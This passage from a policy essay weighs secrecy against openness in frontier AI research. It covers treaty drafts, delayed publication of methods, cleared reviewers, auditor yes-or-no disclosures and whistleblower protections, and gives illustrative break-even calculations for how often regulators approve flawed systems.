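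The MIRI draft has the same weakness. Under Article IX, governments must set up a secure way for researchers to report accidental discoveries to the coalition's technical body. Article X requires that body to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a researcher accidentally found a way to build superintelligence with a dozen chips and reported it, both governments would soon have the method, and the treaty's monitors could not track so few chips.

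As the objection shows, secrecy would not make such a discovery safe, but it could still be much better than publication. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the two governments has a 90% chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that both hold back for five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the method were public and 10,000 groups could use it, each with a 99.9% chance of holding back in a given year, somebody would almost certainly use it within a year.

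But secrecy would also mislead the public, who would go on believing that limits on data centres protected them after two governments had learned otherwise. Officials could announce that a dangerous method exists without describing it, which would at least let voters and other countries demand new safeguards. However, every laboratory would also learn from the announcement that such a method could be found.

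Close contact between the two governments might make cheating harder. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the Second World War alliance, in which American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly without trusting each other. He also notes that the Soviet Union was spying on the American bomb project at the time, which makes the comparison less reassuring. The AI Futures Project hopes for better tools, including reliable lie detectors and ways to audit a computer without exposing private data. It wants people to develop these openly, so that no single government or company controls them.

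### Delays, reviewers and redactions

Some smaller measures could reduce the harm to public judgement under any of these schemes. The simplest is to delay publishing methods but publish risk evidence immediately. Suppose a company releases a model every four months and has to wait a year after each release before explaining how it trained that model. By the time outsiders could study the training of the first model, the company would be releasing its fourth. Outsiders would need the test results and known failures straight away, because a safety case is most useful before people start relying on the model.

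Publishing the methods late would still do some good, because reviewers who know that other experts will eventually see what they approved have a reason to be careful. But the delay should not greatly exceed the time rivals need to find the method themselves. If rivals usually find it in six months, a one-year embargo delays them by six months and outside scientists by twelve.

Independent reviewers with security clearances could examine the methods in the meantime, as long as neither the developer nor the approving agency chose them alone. Under the MIRI draft's rules for inspecting suspected secret sites, both the suspected country and the country that requested the inspection must accept the inspectors. A safety review could similarly let a developer's critics nominate some of the reviewers. The reviewers would also need the right to publish their reasons, as METR did, with any redactions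 marked.

Filtered transparency has a flaw because it requires both governments to approve each report. If each government objected to one finding in five, for unrelated reasons, only 64% of the findings would reach the public. If either could publish a finding without the other's consent, only the 4% to which both objected would stay hidden. Rivalry between the United States and China would encourage disclosure under this second rule, since each has good reason to publicise the other's reckless projects. The rule would work less well for faults that their laboratories share, which both governments might prefer to conceal. Each government would also need to stop the other from publishing methods as risk evidence.

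A sealed laboratory could still let auditors publish a form of yes-or-no answers. The group would block the auditors' reports because long documents can conceal stolen data, but 200 yes-or-no answers hold only 25 bytes, far too little for any useful part of a model. Auditors could state whether training penalised suspicious reasoning, whether the monitors missed a planted attack, and whether any auditor disagreed with the approval. Readers might still infer something about a method from a careless question, and the form would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to ask about. But outsiders would have some specific claims to compare with how the model behaves when they use it.

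That comparison works only if the public can use models close to the ones companies use internally. The critical essay *AI 2040* praises the AI Futures Project for wanting to limit the gap between those internal models and the ones companies sell. Such a rule would reveal no methods, and outsiders would not spend months testing a model that the company had long since replaced.

### Whom a whistleblower may tell

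A researcher who thinks the reviewers have missed something, or officials have hidden it, needs a safe way to tell somebody. Existing laws mostly protect people who tell officials or their employer, and give much less protection to those who tell the public.

| Rule | Whom a researcher may tell | Does it protect speaking to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power over the researcher or the problem | No |
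| New York's general whistleblower law | A supervisor or a public body | No |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | The employer or the authorities | In some cases |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The coalition or a member government | No |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting it. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who found the same evidence by chance would have to rely on other laws. The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. New York's RAISE Act mainly covers what developers must publish and report to the state, so their staff must rely on the general law in the table.

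European law goes further. Scher and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. The underlying directive also protects people who go public after their employer and the authorities have failed to act in time, or who have good reason to believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger. This is close to what the signatories of the 2024 open letter asked AI companies to accept. But the directive protects only reports of lawbreaking, and a dangerous model may break no law. It also leaves national rules on classified information in place, so if a government classified AI methods, people who disclosed much of the evidence could lose the directive's protection.

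The MIRI draft would give whistleblowers stronger protection than any of these laws, but only when they report to the coalition or one of its governments. Governments could not imprison them or cancel their visas, gag clauses in their contracts would be void, and other countries would offer them and their families asylum. They could report any activity that posed a serious risk of human extinction, even if it did not violate the treaty. A researcher who took the evidence to a newspaper would have no protection under the treaty, even if the American and Chinese governments had agreed to overlook the problem.

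A law against sharing methods would make this gap more serious, because researchers could then face prosecutors, and SB 53 restrains only employers. Legislators could include a defence for anyone who publishes evidence of danger but leaves out technical details the public does not need. Researchers would still have to guess which details a court would consider necessary. A short list of things anyone may always publish, such as test scores, reports of accidents and personal opinions, would reduce the guesswork.

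### A break-even example

To make up for worse scrutiny, delay would have to offset the harm from the extra flawed systems that regulators approve. Nobody has measured the rates involved, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that 20% of new AI systems have a dangerous flaw, and that reviewers miss 30% of the flaws when the research is open but 60% when it is secret. Regulators would then approve a flawed system in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases with open research and 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% with secret research.

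Secrecy can make up for weaker review if developers use the extra time it gives them to build better systems. If reviewers miss 60% of the flaws, the share of flawed systems has to fall from 20% to 10% to bring the share with undetected flaws back to 6%. In general, if reviewers miss a share *m* of flaws in the open and *s* in secret, the share of flawed systems has to fall to *m*/*s* of what it was.

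Whether that is realistic depends on how fast safety research progresses. In the earlier example with five laboratories, a ban on communication made ten years of AI progress take 10.6 years in the milder case and 12.9 in the more severe one. Suppose that safety research halves the share of flawed systems every five years. An extra 0.6 years would reduce that share from 20% to 18.4%, and an extra 2.9 years would reduce it to 13.4%. The table shows how often regulators would then approve a flawed system, and how much the result would change with better reviewers.

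| Share of flaws missed under secrecy | Flawed share needed to break even | Flawed approvals after 0.6 extra years | Flawed approvals after 2.9 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| 45% | 13.3% | 8.3% | 6.0% |
| 36% | 16.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Open research gives 6%, so secrecy without better review does worse in both cases. If cleared reviewers, stated redactions and prompt publication of risk evidence cut the share of missed flaws to 36%, secrecy does better than open research in the more severe case and slightly worse in the milder one. These measures can matter as much as the length of the delay.

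The example favours secrecy by assuming that safety research goes as fast in secret as in the open. If fewer people could take part and the flawed share halved only every ten years, an extra 2.9 years would reduce it to 16.4%. With the best reviewers in the table, regulators would then approve a flawed system 5.9% of the time, barely less than the 6% under openness. The example also ignores covert projects, which never ask for approval, and this favours openness. If one of them might build a dangerous system from published methods, that risk has to be added to the 6%.

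Small differences also add up over many decisions. If regulators have a 6% chance of approving each flawed system, and each decision is independent, the chance that they approve at least one of ten flawed systems is 46%. If the chance for each is 12%, that figure rises to 72%. Someone who thinks a single dangerous system could end human control will find both figures intolerable, but this is a better argument for a halt than for secrecy.

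Under a complete halt, regulators approve no new systems, so this problem with secrecy disappears. The MIRI draft comes close to a complete halt, but inspectors would still approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and officials could allow larger ones for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Each approval would depend on a judgement that the resulting model was safe, so the public would need enough evidence to tell whether that judgement was sound.
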